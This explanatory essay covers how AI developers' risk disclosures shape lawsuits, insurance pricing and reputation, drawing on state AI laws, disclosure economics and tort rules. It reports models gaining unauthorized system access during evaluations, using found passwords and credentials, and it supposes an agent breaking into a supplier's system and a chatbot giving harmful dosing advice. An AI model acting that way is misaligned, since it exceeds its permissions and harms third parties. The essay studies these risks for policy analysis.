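# Publishing AI model risk information: effects on liability, insurance and reputation

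## What AI developers publish about risk, and whom it can cost or benefit

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a good deal about the risks of those models, including tests in which a model behaved dangerously, the safeguards they added, and the incidents that happened anyway. The law now requires some of this disclosure, and the rest is voluntary. People who suffer harm can use the documents in court, insurers can use them to decide whether to cover the developer and at what price, and customers, investors and officials use them to judge the company.

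In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed to prospective investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which test a model's hacking ability. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

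Suppose that a year later a company lets a Claude model manage its computers, and the model uses a stray password to enter a supplier's system and damages it. To sue, the supplier (the plaintiff) files a complaint with a court, explaining what happened and why the defendant should pay. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint as legally insufficient. If the judge declines, the case moves to discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal records and lawyers question witnesses under oath. The case may then go to trial, though many end earlier in a settlement, where the defendant pays an agreed sum.

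The supplier's lawyer can use Anthropic's finding as evidence that Anthropic knew by October 2026 that its models could do this sort of thing. Knowledge matters to several kinds of claim, including failure to warn, which alleges that a maker knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not adequately tell those exposed to it. The lawyer can also use the finding to identify records worth requesting: the evaluation logs, the internal review, and the messages about what to fix. Anthropic's lawyers can cite the same finding to argue that the company did warn. The strength of that argument depends partly on whom the warning reached, and a supplier that never bought Claude had little reason to read a share prospectus.

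An underwriter, who works for an insurer, reads the same finding to decide whether to accept a risk, on what terms and at what price. The price, called the premium, roughly covers the loss the insurer expects on average, its expenses, and a risk load, which is an extra sum for uncertainty and for the chance of a very large loss. To take invented figures, if an underwriter thought a developer had a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $50 million claim, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year and the premium would have to exceed that. Anthropic's finding bears on both the chance and the size of a claim, but it can't go directly into this calculation because it gives a count of four models, not a rate. To estimate a rate, the underwriter would also need the number of test runs and some idea of how a test environment compares with a customer's network.

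An underwriter who has to guess at a risk can raise the risk load (the part of the premium that covers uncertainty), refuse the business, or write an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from the cover. Published findings can therefore raise or lower a premium, since bad news raises the expected loss while better information reduces the risk load. The insurer can also pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Reinsurance works best when losses are independent, but a fault in one widely used model could produce losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week, and a reinsurer would then face claims from many insurers at once.

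The customer might be a bank deciding whether to give an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, access to its systems. The bank can act on the finding by keeping passwords out of the agent's reach and limiting its permissions. It can also ask for stronger contract terms or buy from another developer, but a rival that has published nothing similar may have a safer model or may not have looked for the problem. If the bank has read the finding and grants broad access anyway, it has weakened its legal position should a third party later sue it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic told investors that customers could bring claims even where they had configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves.

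### The kinds of document

Test results usually appear in a system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, known failures and safeguards. The main readers of system cards are researchers, journalists and technically minded customers. Lawyers increasingly read them too, and some have quoted them in legal complaints.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows the form. One of its risk tiers covers a model that can solve, half the time, offensive hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the template's imaginary company must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers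 from stealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking capabilities. METR offers these tiers only as an illustration and does not present them as adequate. A framework consists largely of promises, which matters for liability because outsiders can compare what the developer did with a standard in its own words, in addition to using its system card as evidence of what it knew.

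A risk report is the developer's overall argument about whether the danger from its models is acceptable with safeguards in place. METR's template has a report for each model before release and a separate one for internal use, since a company may run a powerful model on its own systems before anyone outside has seen it. Regulators are the obvious audience for the full versions, and the public may get a summary.

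Incident reports describe what happened, when, and whether the model was in internal use at the time. Developers sometimes publish them, but the reports that state laws require go to officials in confidence.

The last kind is the securities filing. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a section on risk factors that could reduce the value of an investment. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and the public version followed on October 26. The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each that day, with trading due to begin on November 19.

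Risk factors fill 93 pages of Anthropic's 335-page statement, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's risk factors fill 38 of more than 250 pages, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. Mills puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

Much of the section covers ordinary risks such as competition, staff and the cost of computing. The rest covers a wider range of harms than a system card usually does. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model (one whose behavior departs from what its developers intend) could undermine that work. The New Republic's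 *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* highlighted passages on more everyday concerns, namely effects on mental health that are not yet fully understood, the particular exposure of minors, and capabilities that may be discovered only after release. Anthropic also listed other companies' accidents as a risk, because a serious incident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation.

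The company also admits in the statement that a catastrophic incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The article compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when traditional policies gave silent cover, neither naming nor excluding the new risk. Insurers responded with exclusions, and a separate market for cyber policies later developed. Insurers have already begun drafting broad exclusions for AI.

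Readers disagree about how frank these disclosures are. Mills calls them unusually candid. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down quite a lot, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company told people who aren't investors little. These views conflict less than they seem to, because risk factors exist to inform buyers of shares and to protect the company from later complaints that it hid something material, which gives it good reason to write at length. Length is therefore weak evidence of candor. It also does little to help an underwriter, who needs to know which dangers are likely.

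### What the law requires

Before 2026, US law did not require developers to publish frameworks or system cards. The California legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, finding that the major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025).

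The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most heavily to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related information, but they must describe the type of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

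SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. According to the California State Assembly, legislators added that exemption during the bill's passage and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

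A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk could lead companies to say nothing about it. The worry is reasonable up to a point, though the commenter gave no example of this happening. Large developers must still address the subject in their frameworks and transparency reports, but they can give little detail in the required summaries and stay silent in interviews, blog posts and research papers.

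The bill amending New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly identical publication duties and the same rule on false statements, with the same exemption. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official code, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). In 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, SB 315, which closely tracks the other two according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), its main addition is an independent audit. A summary by the vendor Carahsoft states that the auditor checks each year whether the developer complies with its own framework, and that the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report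 within 30 days.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports January 1, 2027; audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
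| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, annual |

These penalties are small compared with the companies' revenue, and private citizens cannot collect them. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of the statute itself. But the California and New York laws leave existing rights and remedies in place, so a plaintiff can still sue under older law and cite the published documents in support.

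The duties also cover a narrower range of harms than people sue over. In California and New York, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, through means such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. A chatbot's effect on one vulnerable teenager is outside that definition, and the break-ins by Anthropic's four models probably are too. A critical safety incident under these statutes involves death or bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and nothing reported about the break-ins fits. Developers can therefore still choose whether to publish much of what a plaintiff, an underwriter or a customer would most like to read, unless securities law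 requires them to disclose it.

Europe divides risk information differently between the public and officials. The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect or misleading information. Developers may sign a Code of Practice, which explains the requirements in more detail, to show that they comply. METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, has the developer give full model reports to the EU AI Office and publish summaries where necessary. The template covers harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the European documents may cover some harms that the American statutes leave out.

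### Testing, recording and publishing

Developers make three separate decisions about a danger: whether to test for it, whether to write down the result, and whether to publish it. People who complain that disclosure creates liability often conflate them. Each decision carries different risks, and a legal reform aimed at one may do nothing for the others. For example, a rule that protected published warnings would do little to reassure a company worried about its engineers' internal messages.

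Suppose staff suspect that a model will use any password it comes across. Testing costs money, and a bad result gives the company knowledge it has to act on. Skipping the test avoids that knowledge but protects the company poorly, since a maker can be liable for failing to warn of dangers it should have known about. Large developers are also less free to skip tests, because SB 53 makes it a violation for them to break their own frameworks. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework can owe a penalty whatever the test would have found.

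A written test result lets engineers fix the problem and managers decide about release, but a future plaintiff can also request it. If a company shares bad results only in conversation, lawyers can still question employees under oath about what they heard, and the company's safety work suffers. Some records are also compulsory. California requires companies to keep unredacted documents for five years, and Illinois, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, has retention requirements for audit results.

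By the time a developer considers whether to publish a result, it is usually already in someone's files. Withholding it keeps it from attackers, competitors and the press for a while. But if someone is hurt and sues, discovery may bring it out. The plaintiff's lawyer will then give the first public account, possibly alongside emails from employees who wanted to warn people. A developer with a real prospect of being sued is therefore often choosing between publishing the result and having it exposed later on worse terms.

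Risk information that a developer withholds may never become public through a lawsuit. A judge may dismiss the case before discovery starts, or the parties may settle. Courts can order both sides to keep records confidential, and privilege, a legal rule that keeps some documents out of discovery or evidence, covers much of what a company's lawyers write to it. Many dangers also never injure anyone who sues. A developer that expects few lawsuits could reasonably take the risk of staying silent. It might worry more about disclosure by its own staff, because SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities.

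Internal records and publication dates can also show how long a company knew of a danger before telling outsiders. Some delay is normal. For instance, the SEC had Anthropic's draft registration statement for 21 weeks before the public version appeared. But a plaintiff injured after the company knew of a danger and before it published will ask why it waited.

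## What economic theory predicts about disclosing risk

In the early 1980s, economists began modeling the choice between publishing bad news and keeping quiet. Their first models predicted that sellers who cannot lie will end up revealing everything, even if no law requires it, through a process called unraveling. This prediction rests on assumptions that only partly fit AI developers, and later work explored what happens when those assumptions fail.

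### How silence unravels

Suppose four developers sell similar AI agents. Customers would pay $100 a year for an agent that never caused damage, and they subtract whatever damage they expect to bear themselves. The agents of developers A, B, C and D cause average damage of $10, $20, $30 and $40 a year per customer. Each developer knows its own figure, while customers know only the list of four. (These figures, like all the others in the examples below, are invented.)

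If all four developers stay silent, customers assume the average of $25 and pay $75 for any of the agents. Developer A can do better by proving that its figure is $10 and charging $90. Customers then know that the three silent developers average $30, so the price of those agents drops to $70. B publishes and charges $80. That leaves C and D with an average of $35 and a price of $65, so C publishes and charges $70. Only D is still silent, and customers pay it $60, the same as if it had published.

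Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument works even for a monopolist. No safer rival is needed to start the process, because buyers can do the reasoning themselves. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. If the seller promises at least six apples, they should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same logic, a customer who reads that an agent passed "most" of its security tests should assume the lowest share that the word allows.

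Grossman assumed that sellers tell the truth and can prove their claims at no cost. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and made explicit another assumption, that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Laws against false statements, such as the one in California's SB 53, help keep developers truthful. They do much less to help buyers notice missing information, because a developer can stay silent about a test without saying anything false.

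Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. A bank that reads only the summary of a system card is in a similar position and should make the same assumption about what the summary omits.

Too much disclosure can also hide the truth, and Grossman argued that broad disclosure laws have this effect in securities markets. When an investment goes bad, buyers can sue, claim that the seller left out something important, and search its records for proof. Sellers expect this, so they disclose an enormous amount upfront, some of it irrelevant, until buyers can no longer tell good sellers from bad ones. Anthropic's very long risk factors section may be an example.

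### What stops the unraveling

The simplest obstacle is cost. Suppose publishing costs each developer $8 per customer. A and B still gain by publishing, but C would net only $62, against $65 if it stays silent like D. Disclosure therefore stops with B, and customers can't tell C from D. If the cost rises to $12, B stays silent too.

Verrecchia found in 1983 that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news must be before a firm will publish it (as summarized in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Verrecchia later found that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. AI test results are often an imprecise guide to real use, which should make developers less willing to publish them.

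In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs the same whether the news is good or bad. But a developer's legal cost from publishing is highest when the news is worst, because a plaintiff's lawyer gains little from a clean test result and may gain a lot from an alarming one. The riskiest developers therefore have an extra reason to stay silent, beyond the lower price that customers would pay.

A second obstacle is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the company's share price without changing its future earnings. Disclosing it has no business cost of the kind Verrecchia described, but a manager can still withhold bad news if investors think he may have nothing to disclose.

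Suppose there are also three developers that have never tested their agents. Their average damage is $25, though nobody knows their individual figures. A and B publish as before. The three untested developers, C at $30 and D at $40 all stay silent. The average damage for these five is $29, so customers pay $71 for any of their agents. C stays silent because it would get only $70 by publishing. D gets $71 for an agent that customers would value at $60 if they knew its damage figure. The untested developers also get $71, but customers would pay them $75 if C and D published.

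Inconclusive tests also let sellers hide bad results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test sometimes fails to give a clear answer. The seller announces only good results, so when the seller is silent, the buyer can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. AI developers can use this excuse more often than most manufacturers because evaluators are still working out how to test for many dangers.

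Dye's condition fits AI developers best for harms that the new disclosure laws don't cover. Large frontier developers publish frameworks promising to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so a new model released without those results would look suspicious. But few outsiders know which developers have tested whether an agent will use a password it happens to find, or how a chatbot affects a vulnerable teenager over several months, so customers can learn little from a developer's silence about these harms.

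The drawbacks of disclosure matter for both groups of harms, but probably more for catastrophic risks, where a detailed report could help an attacker, and for harms common enough to produce lawsuits. The California legislature found that developers reported inconsistently before SB 53. These models predict that pattern when unraveling stops partway, although haste or the lack of a common format could also explain it.

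Unraveling is also limited when the victims aren't customers, because it depends on buyers paying less for a product that may hurt them. If a company's AI agent damages a supplier's system, the supplier didn't buy the agent, and the company will have demanded a lower price only if it expected to bear some of the loss. Market pressure alone therefore gives developers little reason to publish information about risks to third parties, who would be most of the victims of a catastrophe.

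### Whether a duty to publish reduces testing

The examples so far treat the set of developers that have tested as fixed. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that choose whether to pay for a test. They found that firms test less when they must publish the results, because a firm that can withhold bad results has less to lose by testing.

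The example of the seven developers shows the size of the effect. When publication is voluntary, a developer that tests can charge $90, $80, $71 or $71, depending on the result. If the four results are equally likely, the average is $78. A developer that doesn't test gets $71, so testing is worth $7 per customer. If the law instead requires developers to publish whatever they find, the four results bring in $90, $80, $70 and $60, an average of $75. Customers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they assume the average damage of $25 and pay it $75 too. The developer therefore gains nothing on average by testing.

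The value of testing falls to zero because the example holds sales fixed. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can also change how much it sells in response to what it learns, so testing keeps some value under a duty to publish, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Compulsory disclosure lets customers avoid dangerous products and stops them from penalizing firms that merely haven't tested. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, and customers hear about the favorable results. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule is better. They showed that if demand falls linearly as price rises, a firm required to disclose gains only half as much from testing as society does, so it tests too little.

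The result applies only partly to AI. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms choose how carefully to build a product before they learn how harmful it is, so firms can't use what they learn to make it safer. An AI developer can retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release. That alone makes testing quite valuable to a developer, even one with a duty to publish the results. The duty should therefore discourage tests mainly where the developer expects to find a problem it can't fix at a reasonable cost.

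Polinsky and Shavell also note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control testing, because it could then require both the tests and their publication. Actual rules require only certain tests. For example, US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. SB 53 holds large developers to the tests they promise in their own frameworks, but a developer worried about bad results can promise less or word the promise loosely. If disclosure laws are discouraging tests, frameworks should be narrower and there should be little research on harms they don't cover.

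### How liability changes the incentive

Liability affects these results differently under the two main legal rules. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model know the required level of care and meet it, so they never pay. The duty to publish therefore discourages testing just as before.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so published test results about the risk don't affect what they will pay. A duty to publish therefore costs the firm nothing and doesn't change how much it tests. The firm still has some reason to test, because it needs to know its future payouts to set a sensible price.

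When customers can take precautions, though, a strictly liable firm wants to publish even bad news, because it doesn't have to pay for accidents that customers prevent. A developer that had to pay for its agents' break-ins would want the bank to know about the stray-password problem and lock its passwords away. Polinsky and Shavell add that the firm needs a defense against customers who fail to take reasonable care, since fully compensated customers would otherwise have little reason to be careful.

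Developers can't rely on either of these results. Nobody has settled how much care a frontier developer must take, so a careful company cannot be sure of escaping a negligence claim, and its own test results may become evidence about whether it did enough. Polinsky and Shavell's model omits this problem because it covers negligence in making a product but not negligence in failing to disclose a danger. Strict liability encourages disclosure only as far as the firm can pay, because once damages exceed a developer's assets and insurance, it loses nothing more from a larger catastrophe.

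Lawsuits can also keep information from the public. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2005 paper by Daughety and Reinganum on firms that settle cases to keep the harmfulness of their products secret. A firm that expects to settle for this purpose has less reason to publish risk information early.

A developer that can't prove its product is safe can try to show it by offering a warranty. In Grossman's analysis, a full warranty costs less for a seller whose product rarely fails, so buyers should distrust any seller who offers less. An AI developer could similarly agree by contract to cover the damage its agent does. However, Grossman assumed that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, and an agent's customer decides what the agent can access. A developer might refuse a full warranty because it distrusts its customers' security, even if its model is safe.

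Price can also indicate how safe a model is, but whether a high or low price suggests safety depends on liability. A high price may be a sign of safety if safety work makes a model more expensive to supply and the developer rarely pays for accidents. If the developer pays for most accidents, the dangerous model may be more expensive to supply, so a low price may be the better sign of safety. Customers who don't know how much liability a developer expects will find it hard to judge safety from price.

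### Two opposite effects on insurance

Insurers want risk information for much the same reason as customers. Suppose developer Alder expects $4 million a year in claims and developer Birch expects $16 million. Each knows its own figure, but the insurer knows only the average, $10 million. Leaving aside expenses and the risk load, the insurer offers each of them cover at a price of $10 million a year. Alder may decide this is a bad deal and go without cover. The insurer is then left with Birch, loses $6 million a year on average, and has to raise the price to $16 million.

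This is adverse selection, the tendency of higher risks to buy more insurance when the insurer can't tell them from lower ones. Milgrom notes that Rothschild and Stiglitz found this pattern in their 1976 model. An insurer can respond by selling full cover at a high price and limited cover at a low one. Birch buys the full cover, while Alder buys the limited policy and carries part of its own risk. Credible published test results would help Alder most, because the insurer could then offer it full cover for $4 million.

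Information can also make a risk uninsurable. Suppose that either Alder or Birch has a hidden flaw that will cause $20 million in claims next year, and nobody, including the developers, knows which. The insurer charges each developer $10 million and pays the claims when they arrive. Each developer has swapped an even chance of losing $20 million for a certain cost of $10 million, which a cautious company would prefer.

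Now suppose outside researchers publish a test showing that the flaw is in Birch's model, before either developer has bought insurance. Alder no longer needs insurance against the flaw, and no insurer will cover Birch for less than the full $20 million. The total loss is the same, but the two companies can no longer share it. This is called the Hirshleifer effect, after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. If both developers had bought their policies before the test came out, Birch would still have been covered. But a one-year policy gives that protection only until renewal, so developers worried about bad news have a reason to seek longer contracts.

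The effect is strongest when nobody can act on the news. If Birch could repair the flaw for $2 million once it knew, publication would cut the total loss from $20 million to $2 million, a saving worth far more than the lost chance to share the risk.

Which effect matters more depends on what the buyer knows before it buys cover. Large developers test their models extensively and usually know more than their insurers, so adverse selection is the more likely problem for them. The Hirshleifer effect is a greater concern for the businesses that use a model, because they rarely know about its flaws in advance and one published finding could make cover more expensive for all of them at the next renewal.

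### One publication decision in numbers

Consider a developer whose tests show that its agent uses stray passwords. No law requires it to publish the result. It estimates the following:

- The chance that the agent harms someone who sues is 10%.
- If the developer withholds the result, there is a 50% chance that the plaintiff finds it through discovery.
- If the plaintiff never sees the result, the developer pays $20 million on average, because the case is weaker.
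- If the plaintiff has the result, ordinary damages, which compensate for the loss, average $40 million.
- If the developer hid the result and the plaintiff finds it, the court adds $60 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.
- Publishing costs $3 million at once in lost sales and bad press.

If the developer withholds the result, a lawsuit would cost it either $20 million or $100 million with equal probability, an average of $60 million. With a 10% chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost is $6 million. If it publishes, it loses $3 million immediately and faces a 10% chance of paying $40 million, for an expected cost of $7 million, which is $1 million more than withholding.

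In symbols, let *p* be the chance of harm and a lawsuit, *q* the chance that discovery finds the result, *L* the average payment when it stays hidden, *D* ordinary damages when the plaintiff has it, *P* punitive damages and *R* the immediate cost to reputation. Publishing is cheaper when

*R* < *p* × [*qP* − (1 − *q*)(*D* − *L*)].

The first term in the brackets is the punitive damages that the developer avoids by publishing. The second is the cost of giving evidence to plaintiffs who would not otherwise have found it. With the figures above, the right side is $2 million, less than the $3 million cost to reputation.

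Small changes can reverse the choice. Each row below changes one estimate and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Expected cost of withholding | Expected cost of publishing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 million | $7.0 million | Withhold |
| Chance of harm rises to 20% | $12.0 million | $11.0 million | Publish |
| Chance that discovery finds the result rises to 70% | $7.6 million | $7.0 million | Publish |
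| Punitive damages rise to $100 million | $8.0 million | $7.0 million | Publish |
| Cost to reputation falls to $1 million | $6.0 million | $5.0 million | Publish |
| The published warning cuts the chance of harm to 6% | $6.0 million | $5.4 million | Publish |
| Courts never award punitive damages | $3.0 million | $7.0 million | Withhold |

If the other figures stay the same, publishing becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 62.5%. A company with careful engineers who write everything down may well be above that level, while one that settles most cases early may be far below it. Publishing also becomes the better choice, again with the other figures unchanged, if warning customers prevents more than a quarter of the harm. A manager who cares mostly about this year's results could still withhold, because the damage to reputation comes now and any lawsuit may be years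 away.

The legal duty to publish in SB 53 would not make publishing cheaper than withholding, even if the law covered this result and the state were certain to collect the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. Withholding would then cost $7 million, the same as publishing. A lawsuit could have a larger effect, because a developer that has seen a plaintiff use its disclosures against it may raise its estimate of *D* and publish less afterward.

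With the same figures, a developer might have reason to avoid the test altogether. If it doesn't test, there is no result to find, and it faces a 10% chance of paying perhaps $20 million, an expected cost of $2 million. If it tests and gets a bad result, its cheapest option costs $6 million, so it is $4 million better off not knowing if it can't do anything about the problem. But suppose a $1 million repair cuts the chance of harm to 1%. Even if the developer keeps the result secret and a lawsuit costs as much as it would without the repair, its total expected cost falls to $1.6 million, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $400,000.

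## How the law treats a published risk statement

The stray-password example assumed that a lawsuit costs a developer twice as much when the plaintiff has the developer's test results. Several legal rules could create such a difference, and a few could reduce it.

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "the model sometimes gives dangerous advice in long conversations." A user, Dana, then asks the model about her heart medicine in a conversation lasting three weeks. Late in that conversation, she doubles her dose on the model's advice and ends up in hospital. Few courts have ruled on injuries like hers, so her lawyer and the developer's will both argue from older cases about cars, drugs and machinery.

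### Knowledge and reasonable care

Dana will probably claim negligence. She has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of injury it could have foreseen. She doesn't need a contract with the developer, because a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

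A published risk statement helps a plaintiff most in showing that the harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that when AI companies acknowledge that people could misuse their models, courts will be more willing to find the misuse foreseeable. The same reasoning applies when a company acknowledges that its model could give bad advice. But courts apply the concept flexibly. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

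The developer can answer that "dangerous advice" referred to something else, such as instructions for home wiring. Dana's lawyer will then use discovery to ask for the tests that the sentence was based on. If testers asked about medicines, the vague wording won't help the developer. If they never did, Dana has a weaker claim that the developer knew of the risk, though she can still argue that it should have tested such an obvious use.

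Publishing no such sentence would give a rival only limited protection, because someone injured by the rival's model could cite this developer's card to argue that anyone in the industry should have known about the problem.

Knowing about a danger isn't enough to make the developer negligent. Dana also has to point to something reasonable that the developer could have done, such as limiting the length of conversations or retraining the model on medical questions. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. But following them isn't a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care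 because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If every developer tests only short conversations and longer tests would be cheap, a court could likewise find that they all breached their duty of care.

A developer's own policy is also evidence. Suppose its safety framework promises to test each model in conversations of 200 messages, but the developer skipped that test for Dana's model. Most American courts let a jury hear about a broken internal rule but don't treat the rule as the legal standard, because otherwise a company with ambitious rules would be worse off than a company with none. Jurors may still treat the rule as the standard.

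Breaking a statute is more serious, because courts often treat it as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute aims to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. The skipped test may also have broken SB 53, but that law is about catastrophic risk, so Dana would struggle to show that legislators meant it to cover a case like hers.

### Warnings and punitive damages

Dana can also claim failure to warn. The developer can hardly deny knowing about a danger it described in print, so the dispute will be over whether it warned her adequately. Few people read a system card before asking about their medicine, and the developer could have put the same sentence in the chat window. Her lawyer will point out that the company chose to tell researchers about the danger but not users.

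Even if Dana had read the sentence, it wouldn't have told her how often the problem occurs, on which subjects, or what to do about it. The developer would have a much better defense if the app had shown her a notice every fifty messages, advising her to start a new conversation and check doses with a pharmacist. Even if the warning was inadequate, Dana normally has to show that a better one would have changed what she did.

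If she had used the model through a pharmacy's app, the developer could argue that it had warned the pharmacy and reasonably relied on the pharmacy to warn customers. That argument is stronger if the developer sent the pharmacy the card or put the warning in the contract between them. Some people at risk never use the model, such as a patient whose carer follows its advice. The developer can't easily warn them, so it has more reason to fix the problem.

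Punitive damages depend on how the developer behaved. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect the conduct to an officer, director or managing agent.

A system card is useful evidence that the company's leaders knew about the danger, since some of them probably approved the card. Whether they disregarded the danger depends on what they did next. They may have paid for a fix or delayed the release, or they may have rejected a cheap safeguard because it would make users chat less. But publication helps the developer defend against a fraud claim, because a company that wants to hide a danger doesn't usually publish it. The $60 million of punitive damages in the stray-password example was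 for hiding the result, which Dana couldn't accuse the developer of doing.

### Getting the card into evidence

Courts generally exclude hearsay from evidence. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opponent offers it. Dana can therefore use the card to prove that the model gives dangerous advice. She can use an engineer's blog post or internal message in the same way if it concerned the engineer's work.

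The developer can't use this rule to prove what its own card says, such as that testers ran 5,000 conversations and found few problems. To prove that, it will usually need a witness who can answer questions about the tests. It can use the card to show that it gave a warning, because that only requires showing that it made the statement, whether or not the statement is true.

If a defendant takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the plaintiff from using it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might put off a repair for fear that jurors would treat it as an admission of fault. The rule covers warnings and design changes as well as repairs, as Stephenson notes in *Alone and Out of Excuses*. A plaintiff can still use these measures for other purposes, such as showing that a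 repair was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

Federal appeals courts used to disagree about whether the rule covered product liability. A 1997 amendment settled that it did, although Stephenson describes the Tenth Circuit as refusing to apply it.

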